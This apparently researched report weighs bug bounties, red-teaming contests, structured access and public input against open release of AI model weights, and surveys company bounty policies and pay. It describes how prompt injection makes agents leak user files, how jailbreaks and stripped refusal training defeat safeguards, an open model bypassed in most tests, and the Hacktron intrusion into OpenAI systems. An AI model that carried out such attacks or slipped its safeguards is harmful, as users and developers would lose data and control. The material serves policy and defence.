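# Bug Bounties and Public Participation as Alternatives to Releasing AI Model Weights

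## What open release gives outsiders, and what a closed developer can offer instead

Bug bounties and public participation programmes let people outside an AI company test its models, or influence how they behave, without the company releasing the weights. Software firms have long paid outsiders who report security holes. AI developers have adopted the practice, and some now also pay for reports of harmful answers, hold contests to attack a model, give selected researchers special access, or ask the public what a model should refuse to do. A developer can instead publish a model's weights so that anyone can examine and change the model, as Meta, DeepSeek and Amazon have done with some of theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their strongest models.

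### What holding the weights allows

A language model turns text into numbers, runs a very long calculation on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the values used at each step of the calculation. During training, a computer adjusts them little by little until the model does better at its task, so they hold what the model has learned. Running the model also takes its architecture (the code that lays out the steps) and inference code that carries out the steps. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders can easily write their own inference code. Few of them could afford to produce the weights. The paper estimates that training the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Anyone with a copy could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour.

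Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, with or without the code and training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, and other people use the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets their programs send requests to the developer's computers.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an AI company. They can watch which internal values change as the model works on a question. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on examples they choose to add a skill or remove an unwanted behavior. And they can keep their copy for as long as they like. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, lists this as one of the benefits of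 open weights, because nobody can alter or withdraw a model that a user has built on. A closed developer may offer some of this through its API, particularly fine-tuning, but it sets the limits and can retire the model when it chooses.

Open release is permanent. A developer can take down its download page, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can pass them on. Even a restricted release can become an open one. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, but someone leaked them a week later.

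Once others have copies of the weights, the developer loses most of its control over misuse. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help are separate from the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. A person who runs a private copy can do without them. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, is part of the weights, but AISI notes that people with access to them can often reverse it easily. Publishing a repaired version only partly helps. Seger and colleagues explain that an update to ordinary software usually benefits the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so people who wanted that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

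### Three benefits and their substitutes

Because of this permanence, Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to publish. They did not say this of any existing model, and they accepted that open release had until then done more good than harm for most software and AI. They said the developer of such a model should first work out why it wanted to publish, and then look for a less risky way to achieve the same end. They found three main reasons for publishing: letting outsiders evaluate the model, speeding up progress, and spreading control over AI beyond a few companies. They proposed other ways to pursue each.

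A bounty pays people for valid reports of flaws. Security bounties cover flaws in software and infrastructure, such as a leak of user data, while safety bounties cover harmful model behaviour and failures of the model's safeguards. A red-teaming contest invites people to attack a system under common rules and awards prizes for the best results. Structured access gives selected outsiders more access to a closed model than ordinary users have, under conditions and without publishing the weights. Public input is any process through which people outside the company say how a model should behave or how the company should govern it.

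| Benefit of open release | How published weights provide it | Substitutes that Seger and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Anyone can search the model for bugs, biases and dangerous behaviour | Independent auditors with privileged access; outside red teams; release in stages; safety bounties |
| Faster progress | Anyone can adapt the model, build on it or use it for research | Plugins; research APIs; weights for vetted partners only; large prizes for safety research |
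| Spread of control | People outside the large companies can shape what AI becomes | Public deliberation; democratically chosen boards; regulation |

Anyone who runs a programme at a closed developer, or has to judge one, can hold it against these three rows.

Outside evaluators look for discrete bugs and complex safety challenges, which make different demands on them. A discrete bug is a flaw such as an interface glitch, a data exposure or a faulty login check, and the developer can usually fix it quickly and cheaply once it is reported. A complex safety challenge is a behaviour that nobody designed and that the developer may not understand. It may be an ability that appears only in larger models, or one that goes unnoticed until a user finds the right request or connects the model to other software, sometimes many months after release. Some behaviours appear only after someone alters the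 weights, so evaluators must be able to fine-tune the model to find them.

Seger and colleagues judge open release less useful for discrete bugs than for complex safety challenges. For bugs, a bounty can attract many of the same extra testers, but those who cannot see the code and other materials will miss things, and users of a closed service cannot write a fix and send it back, as users of open software do. The case for a bounty is weaker for complex challenges, because nobody knew when the paper was written how much working through an API would limit testers. Seger and colleagues cite one early trial, in which OpenAI offered API prizes worth $20,000 in total for reports on ChatGPT and received more than 1,500. Few of the reported problems were new to OpenAI's red team, but the company learned which routes of attack people tried most. The prizes were small and OpenAI gave the trial little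 publicity, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-funded bounty could find.

The same distinction supports Seger and colleagues' view of the risk. When researchers publish a security flaw in ordinary software, attackers would probably have found it anyway, the repair usually fixes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair to users, so defenders gain more than attackers. With a model, developers may not know where a fault comes from, the repair is often partial, and old copies keep the fault. Seger and colleagues therefore expected publishing highly capable models to help attackers relatively more, but they called this conclusion tentative and thought it would vary from model to model.

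The paper separates three kinds of AI progress. Open release helps most with integration, or fitting a model to new uses, because thousands of developers can try things out. It helps less with the race to build more powerful models, which needs computing power and staff that few groups outside the large companies have (and whether anyone should speed up that race is disputed). Safety research falls in between. Tests that compare a model's answers often need only an API, while research on a model's internal workings needs something close to the weights. The proposed substitutes are plugins that connect a closed model to other services, and special access for vetted developers and researchers. The paper concedes that such methods "do not necessarily cover all losses from not open-sourcing", but they carry less risk and a developer can combine them.

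Open release is weakest at giving outsiders control. Seger and colleagues divide the "democratisation" of AI into development, use, profits and governance. Published weights do most for development, since programmers everywhere can modify the model. They do least for governance, because being able to download a file gives people who cannot program almost no say over the rules. The publishing company may even gain influence, as outside developers improve its product for free and become recruits who already know its tools. The company also usually decides by itself whether to publish, on behalf of everyone the result may affect. A citizens' assembly or public vote could in principle give people a say that open release does not, provided that the company acts on the outcome.

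### The reply from defenders of open models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, dispute the claims that substitutes could recover most of the value of open weights and that the danger of publishing them is well established. Some of them worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though they wrote on their own behalf.

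They first argue that the developer of a closed model decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for every user, whereas a community that has the weights can change the model without persuading anyone. Even if a company consults the public well, it still sets the rules. They also argue that local use protects confidential data in medicine and finance in a way that no API can. For research, they note that scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has retired, and that some studies need outputs that a closed developer's filters block. One group that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, had to use models without safety filters for that reason. Finally, when many products depend on the same few closed models, a fault in one model affects every product that uses it. Bounties and contests do not aim to provide most of these benefits.

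Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that weights alone do not let a researcher trace a bias to its source in the training data, or check whether a test's questions were in that data. Few developers publish their training data. A survey of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

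On danger, their main idea is marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older tools. An open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but if the same information is on the internet, the model has added little. To estimate marginal risk they propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
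2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add to this.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks was one of the six; on this scoring, it lacked both an account of the existing risk and evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right, but argue that it cannot, on its own, show that open models have made the world more dangerous.

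In two worked examples, the authors reached opposite conclusions about the added risk of open models. For automated searches for software holes, they judged it low in early 2024, because attackers had used such tools for years, they knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems first. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable. Open image models let people with no special skill produce pictures of a particular person on a laptop or phone, users could easily get round the developers' restrictions, and victims had already suffered harm. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post presenting an earlier policy brief, argues from such cases that lawmakers would do better to act downstream of developers, for instance against sites that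 spread the images or the specialised models, than to impose rules on developers that would amount to a ban on open release.

In their framework, Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. Its safeguards can fail, so anyone who compares open with closed release needs to know how often they do. Bounties and contests produce this kind of evidence. A company that keeps its model closed on safety grounds but never lets outsiders attack the safeguards leaves its main argument untested.

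By January 2025 most experts had accepted marginal risk as the right measure, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which also described the measure's chief weakness. Each release is compared with the models already available, so a series of open models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass the test while the total risk rises substantially. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring every release against it. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot catch dangers that nobody has thought of.

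Their low estimate for hacking is outdated. They explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each cost roughly $1,000. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a controlled test, so it is evidence of what the model can do but not of how often criminals use it.

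The safeguards of open models offer little resistance. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using attacks that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They write for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards of two earlier open models barely hindered its testing.

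Defenders use open models too. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing these models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

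### How far apart open and closed models are in late 2026

How much a closed developer can still withhold depends on what others have already published. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points.

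Other measurements give similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of general ability. In hacking, the field that worries governments most, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry and AISI tested different models on different tasks, so their results do not show that the gap has widened again.

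These figures probably make open models look somewhat closer than they are. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 tests some time after January 2025, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

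Even on the larger estimates, withholding a model's weights delays public access to its abilities by less than a year. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders in April 2026, because the model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. By September, Fasano and colleagues found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. AISI describes the interval as preparation time for defenders. A bounty that strengthens a closed model's safeguards is most useful during that interval. Afterwards it still prevents misuse of that company's own service, but a determined attacker can use an open model instead.

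The safety argument for staying closed is thus strongest for the few models that are more capable than every open one. Publishing a closed model no more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro would carry little marginal risk. A company that declines to publish such a model probably has commercial reasons or thinks the total risk is already too high. Developers of open models face the same question when they release a model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

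Outsiders can already get much of what open release promises from other companies' weights. A researcher who wants to study how language models work, or a firm that wants to run a model on its own machines, can download a strong one today. Some of what they learn also applies to closed models. Seger and colleagues describe an attack method that researchers developed on open models and that then worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. But outsiders can't use Kimi's weights to find out whether a particular closed model's filters hold, how that model behaves after fine-tuning, or whether its developer has fixed a fault that users reported. They depend on the closed developer for that information, and for any say in the rules its model follows.

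## Deciding which flaws to pay for and how much

A company setting up a bounty must first choose its scope, meaning which systems outsiders may test and which kinds of flaw earn money. Testers mostly look for flaws within that scope, because those pay, and the company commits to checking and fixing what they find. The scope also limits how far a bounty can substitute for releasing a model's weights. People who have the weights can study any behaviour that interests them, but the developer of a closed model pays only for findings within the scope it chose.

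### Why security flaws suit a bounty better than model behaviour

Software companies designed bounties for flaws that anyone can reproduce. Suppose a researcher finds that changing one digit in a web address brings up another customer's invoice. The researcher sends the company the steps, and an engineer repeats them and gets the same result. Nobody disputes that this is a fault, since the company never meant to show customers each other's invoices. The engineer fixes the code and repeats the steps to confirm that the invoice no longer appears, and the company pays once.

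Harmful answers from a language model are harder to handle this way. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a harmful answer on one attempt may get a refusal on the next. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, and a paragraph on how a poison works may be dangerous to give to one reader but an ordinary pharmacology lesson for another. Repairs to a model are often partial, so a slightly different request may still get a harmful answer after the developer has retrained the model or added a filter. A company that paid for every such variant could pay hundreds of times for one weakness.

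OpenAI gave much the same reason for leaving model behaviour out of its first bounty, which it opened in April 2023 for flaws in its software and infrastructure. The mid-2024 version of its rules describes safety problems as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI paid nothing for jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block), harmful answers or invented facts, unless they also caused a security breach that it could verify. Testers could report these problems through a separate form, without payment.

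*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a survey of AI companies' policies on reporting flaws, reports that Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That argument is sound when a user coaxes a model into swearing, but much weaker when a user gets help with a biological weapon, because the victims would be other people. Google's other reason, that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, applies in both cases.

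Piao and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that the result of a failure matters more than its cause. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it acts against its user. If the system then sends the user's private files to a stranger, the breach is as clear as one caused by a faulty login, even though the weakness lies in the model. A company that takes this view can define its scope as a list of forbidden results, such as leaked data or unapproved purchases, and let testers produce them by any method.

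Harmful text fits this approach less well. The paper compares chatbots with spell-checkers, noting that nobody expects a spell-checker's makers to stop it from correcting an abusive letter, and suggests that the public simply demands more of AI. The comparison is incomplete, though, because a model can supply knowledge that the user lacked instead of just tidying what they have already written.

### What AI companies accept

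Piao and colleagues surveyed 264 companies that make AI models, applications or tools, drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and a standard contact file for a way to report flaws, and found none for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying for them, and most of the rest gave little more than an email address.

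Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make their own models the figure was 48%. The researchers then counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
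| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucinations, but one in seven is 14%. All the shares are based on small numbers. The 90% for model extraction means that policies accepted it in nine of the ten cases where they mentioned it. Most of the 264 companies did not mention it.

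Companies are most willing to pay when a flaw exposes customers' data or their own property. A bounty for model extraction pays outsiders to help keep the weights closed. Eight companies said they excluded flaws because the reports showed no measurable harm, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, and four thought the risk was low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix the problem directly. The difficulty of repair may still explain some of the other answers, since a company has little reason to call a behaviour a fault if it cannot remove it.

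Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- Proactive companies (46) told researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explained in detail what they wanted, and many of the nine published testing guides. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, mostly added AI products or flaws to existing lists. The remaining eight, then including OpenAI, offered a separate channel that paid nothing.
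- Silent companies (115) accepted reports of flaws but did not mention AI. Some used a bounty platform whose form had a category for AI flaws, which told a researcher how to file a report but not whether the company would accept it.
- Restrictive companies (103) either had no channel, as in 96 cases, or explicitly refused reports about AI.

A company may fix an AI flaw even if its policy does not mention AI. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had no AI rules in its policy, but it fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs on a user's computer, though a researcher could not have known in advance that it would. Policies that mentioned AI were also clearer in other respects. Of these, 65% had a section on how the company would handle and answer reports, compared with 31% of the others. This is probably because companies with well-developed bounties were more likely to have thought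 about AI, not because mentioning AI made their policies clearer.

The survey also traced 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025. Tripadvisor made the first in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product. Most companies decided what testers could report before they decided how much to pay. They were often slow to change their rules. Researchers published the first attack that copied a model through its ordinary service in 2016, but no company in the survey explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

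The researchers compared these policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, to see whether the policies covered the harm AI has caused. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Much of the policies' text dealt with technical attacks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave much attention to model theft and adversarial examples, each of which accounted for few of the incidents.

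This mismatch is real but probably smaller than the figures suggest. Journalists notice a chatbot that insults people, while a company may quietly fix a data leak or never learn that someone exploited it. The researchers also could not see private bounties or internal testing. They recommend that companies at least collect and track reports of offensive answers and share data with outside researchers, who could then study how much harm occurs. They do not conclude that companies should pay for every offensive answer.

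### OpenAI's security and safety bounties

OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards paying for reports about model behaviour. It opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can transfer reports between the two programmes.

| | Security bounty | Safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Flaws in software and infrastructure, including access to data or functions beyond a user's permissions | Prompt injection against a user's agent; other harmful actions by agents; leaks of OpenAI's secrets; ways to evade bans or controls on automated use |
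| Excludes | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations without a security breach | Jailbreaks; breaches of content rules without demonstrable harm |
| Top reward in March 2026 | $100,000 | $7,500 |

An agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as browsing the web or sending email. OpenAI accepts a prompt injection against an agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. Staff can test whether an attack meets this threshold even though models behave randomly, but a few trials will not settle a borderline case. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten trials, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in a hundred.

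The threshold makes reports easier to judge, but it doesn't closely reflect harm. An injection that works one time in ten would hijack about a hundred agents if a thousand people's agents read the page it was on. To rank reports by harm, a company could multiply the success rate by the number of people exposed and the damage to each, and ask only for enough trials to estimate the rate.

SecurityWeek reports that to earn the highest safety reward, a tester must also find a severe problem, show that it occurs consistently and suggest how to fix it. OpenAI may pay for harms outside its listed categories, case by case, if discrete steps would remedy them. In effect, the safety bounty covers the model behaviour that most resembles ordinary software bugs. A researcher who finds that a model gives subtly bad medical advice, and has no fix to offer, would probably earn nothing from either programme.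 Neither programme covers jailbreaks. OpenAI pays for them only in separate campaigns, such as its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered invited testers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many forbidden requests.

Google and Microsoft make a similar distinction. In October 2025 Google combined its AI rewards into a single programme, with a standard top award of $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses. The largest awards are for attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and harmful content through feedback tools in its products instead. Microsoft opened a bounty for the AI features of its Bing search engine in October 2023, with rewards of up to $15,000. Its severity table for AI, one of the most detailed that Piao and colleagues found, ranks attacks by what they do to the system, such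 as manipulating its answers or extracting private information. Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the survey, mainly to adjust severity and pay.

### Twitter's bounty for bias

The best-known attempt to pay people for finding social harms came before chatbots were common. In 2020, Twitter users complained that the tool that cropped photos for previews favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own tests found a modest bias in that direction, and by mid-2021 the company had largely stopped using the tool. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, who worked on machine-learning ethics at Twitter, then held a contest with the hacker conference DEF CON, inviting outsiders to look for other harms in the tool. Entrants had about a week, and prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500.

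Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize by generating artificial faces and altering them little by little until the tool's model rated them as more eye-catching. The changes tended to make the faces slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Another entry showed that the tool cropped out older and disabled people, and a third showed that it favored text in Latin script over Arabic.

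The judges used a scoring sheet for these entries because they had no broken rule to check them against, as an engineer does with a data leak. The sheet gave points for the kind of harm and took into account its severity and how many people it affected. This made disputed harms comparable enough to award prizes, but the judgements were still open to dispute.

The contest showed that outsiders could find biases that a company had not reported. But Twitter had published the model and the cropping code, so entrants could run as many tests as they liked on their own machines. They had the benefits of open release for one small model that the company no longer relied on. The result does not show that people could find similar biases as easily in a closed chatbot, which they can test only by sending it requests.

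Twitter did not make the contest permanent, and it dismissed most of the ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Chowdhury later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that has run bias bounties for other organisations. A few companies still look for bias through their own programmes. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, gives testers an example query for detecting bias in its AI. But the search for social harms has mostly moved from standing bounties to separate contests.

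### How companies set rewards

Most programmes begin with severity, which combines the damage a flaw could do with how easily someone could exploit it. Under OpenAI's mid-2024 rules, reports were first rated on a five-level scale from Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the programme. OpenAI could then change the rating based on likelihood or impact, and paid nothing for the lowest level. Google assesses impact and the probability of abuse separately, and Meta publishes factors that reduce a payment.

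Bounty programs do not agree on how much to pay for AI flaws. Of the 33 that Piao and colleagues found with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary flaw. OpenAI's safety bounty is an extreme case, with a maximum reward less than a tenth of its security bounty's.

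A company that sets rewards by severity alone may find that no one does the work. A tester with a one-in-ten chance of finding a $5,000 flaw in a month would earn $500 on average. The real figure is lower because OpenAI credits only the first person to report a flaw. Soon after OpenAI opened its security bounty, over 4,500 researchers had signed up and the company had accepted 50 flaws, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Nearly all of the researchers had therefore earned nothing. For problems that need months of study, a company can pay for the work instead of the result. By March 2025, OpenAI had funded 28 projects through security grants, some of them on prompt injection, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

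Other buyers may want the flaw. Brokers buy attacks on phones and browsers and resell them to governments, and in 2019 one of them, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. Few bounties try to match such prices. Bounties offer legal payment and public credit, and many researchers would not sell to a broker anyway. A flaw in an AI company's own servers is also less durable than one in a phone, because the company can fix it for everyone at once. A thief who wanted customers' data or a model's weights might still pay a great deal for a few hours of access.

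Advertised maximums are a poor guide to what testers usually receive. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that testers found 14 flaws on the first day of OpenAI's programme in April 2023 and earned an average of $1,287.50. The top reward was then $20,000, and most rewards were between $200 and $6,500. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). A year later, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* (Quinn) reported that the company had rewarded 417 security flaws in all and that payments over the previous three months averaged $590.95. The first two safety rewards averaged $500. Testers may have been reporting more minor flaws by then, but the higher maximum had clearly not raised the typical payment.

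In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws. The midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The base maximum for exceptional findings remains $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

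One bonus, a multiplier, rewards well-written reports with a reliable demonstration, which help engineers isolate the fault and see what it could do. A five-level loyalty scheme pays more to testers at higher levels, and short campaigns pay extra for testing new features. OpenAI had already tried a temporary bonus in 2025, when it offered $400 to $13,000, double its usual range, for certain access control flaws, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

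### Whether higher pay brings better reports

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers over about three years. Each programme cost a little under $600,000, about as much as employing one security researcher over that period, and outsiders found roughly a quarter of the security flaws fixed in each browser. Google paid 501 rewards for flaws in Chrome, most of them modest and a few very large. Mozilla paid 190 for flaws in Firefox, nearly all at a flat $3,000. The study suggests that a small chance of a large payment attracts more testers than a steady rate, although the browsers and their security teams differed in other ways too.

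Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to pay. Their estimated elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that pays 10% more can expect only 1% to 2% more reports. If the same relationship held for an increase as large as OpenAI's, quadrupling rewards would bring 15% to 32% more reports and raise total spending about fivefold. This projection is uncertain because the estimate comes from smaller differences in pay. Still, the low elasticity suggests that many testers care about things other than money, such as practice and reputation, and that raising every reward is an expensive way to get more reports.

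*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined the number and quality of reports to Google's programme before and after July 2024, when the company raised rewards by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. Google then received more high-value reports. Experienced testers shifted to the better-paid flaws, and skilled new researchers joined the programme. Other things may have changed at Google at the same time, and some of the authors worked there, but this is the closest evidence on the effects of what OpenAI did in November.

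The two results are compatible, because higher pay may do little to increase the total number of reports and still change which flaws people look for. A company with a limited budget would therefore do better to raise rewards for the flaws it fears most than to raise all rewards. OpenAI's increase partly did this, since it covered medium flaws and above. Its campaigns for new features also have some support. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) found that testers tend to move to newly opened programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found.

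Larger rewards can also attract worthless reports, particularly now that AI can write them in bulk. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how this problem led GitHub to split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026. All of these studies concern security flaws. Nobody has comparable data on whether $7,500 or $75,000 would bring better reports about model behaviour, where the effort needed and the chance of acceptance are both harder to predict.

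### The Hacktron break-in

A break-in at OpenAI in 2026 tested the scope and prices of its bug bounty. Hacktron, a company that sells security testing tools, had begun looking for flaws at leading AI developers. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how three Hacktron researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, used Anthropic's Claude to get from a fault in image-processing software to one of OpenAI's internal code repositories in less than 72 hours.

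The researchers started with OpenAI's public support forum, which runs on Discourse, another company's software. A flaw in how Discourse handled uploaded images let them take over the forum's server. A second flaw, in the system that lets one OpenAI login work across several services, then gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. One of those people was an OpenAI employee whose account for Codex, the company's coding tool, was connected to its internal code. To prove they had access, the researchers had Codex propose a harmless change to that code. They avoided looking at sensitive information and reported both flaws.

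OpenAI repaired its login system about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse received its report on a Saturday and had a fix by Monday. Bounties handle flaws like these well because the company can reproduce and fix them.

The route in, however, began outside the bounty's scope. Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's programme did not officially cover testing of the forum. This limit would have kept a researcher who followed the rules strictly from taking the first step, but it would not have deterred a criminal. Companies often leave out services that other firms supply, since they cannot authorise attacks on someone else's software or repair it themselves. But when a company's own systems share a login with such a service, a flaw in the service can expose those systems too. One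 remedy is to accept reports about any route that ends in the company's own systems, and to provide a copy of the outside software that people may safely test.

OpenAI paid $6,500 for its part of the problem. The researchers had spent up to $3,000 on AI use, so they may have been left with as little as $3,500 for the work of three people. They also gained wide publicity, which is worth something to a security company. An independent tester without a product to sell might have judged the search a poor use of time. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reported the payment on 18 September, too early for it to qualify for the November increase, which OpenAI backdated by only 30 days.

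AI also reduced the effort the attack took. Claude Opus 4.8 found the image flaw but could not turn it into an attack that worked reliably on the forum software's standard version. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers had a working attack overnight. When the effort needed to find a flaw falls this quickly, a given reward may attract more testers. Criminals also need less effort, so a company has more reason to get reports early.

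OpenAI responded by working more closely with some outside testers. On 6 November it announced that Hacktron would examine the connections between its systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Four days earlier, it had also announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work with its staff and use its models to attack its defences. Invited testers can examine systems that a public bounty leaves out, and the company can direct them to the parts that worry it most. But because the company chooses the testers, their work is less independent than a bounty that anyone can enter.

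## Running an invited bounty against one safeguard

Standing bounties usually exclude jailbreaks, partly because a company could have to pay repeatedly for variants of one weakness. An invited bounty avoids this by testing one safeguard against one kind of harm. The company gives selected testers a fixed list of forbidden questions and pays the full reward only for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic has run such bounties since 2024 and published detailed results. OpenAI has run them since July 2025 and published the rules, but apparently no results.

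The safeguard in Anthropic's tests is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic first writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. Claude then writes many example requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When testers find a weakness, staff can revise the list or add examples, train a new version and invite people to attack it.

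### Choosing the harm and defining a win

Anthropic chose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the subject of its bounty. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why the company looked for universal jailbreaks in particular. A person without scientific training trying to make such a weapon would need detailed help with many steps and could not easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that worked on one question in ten would be of little use to them, but a universal one would in effect give them a model with no safeguards.

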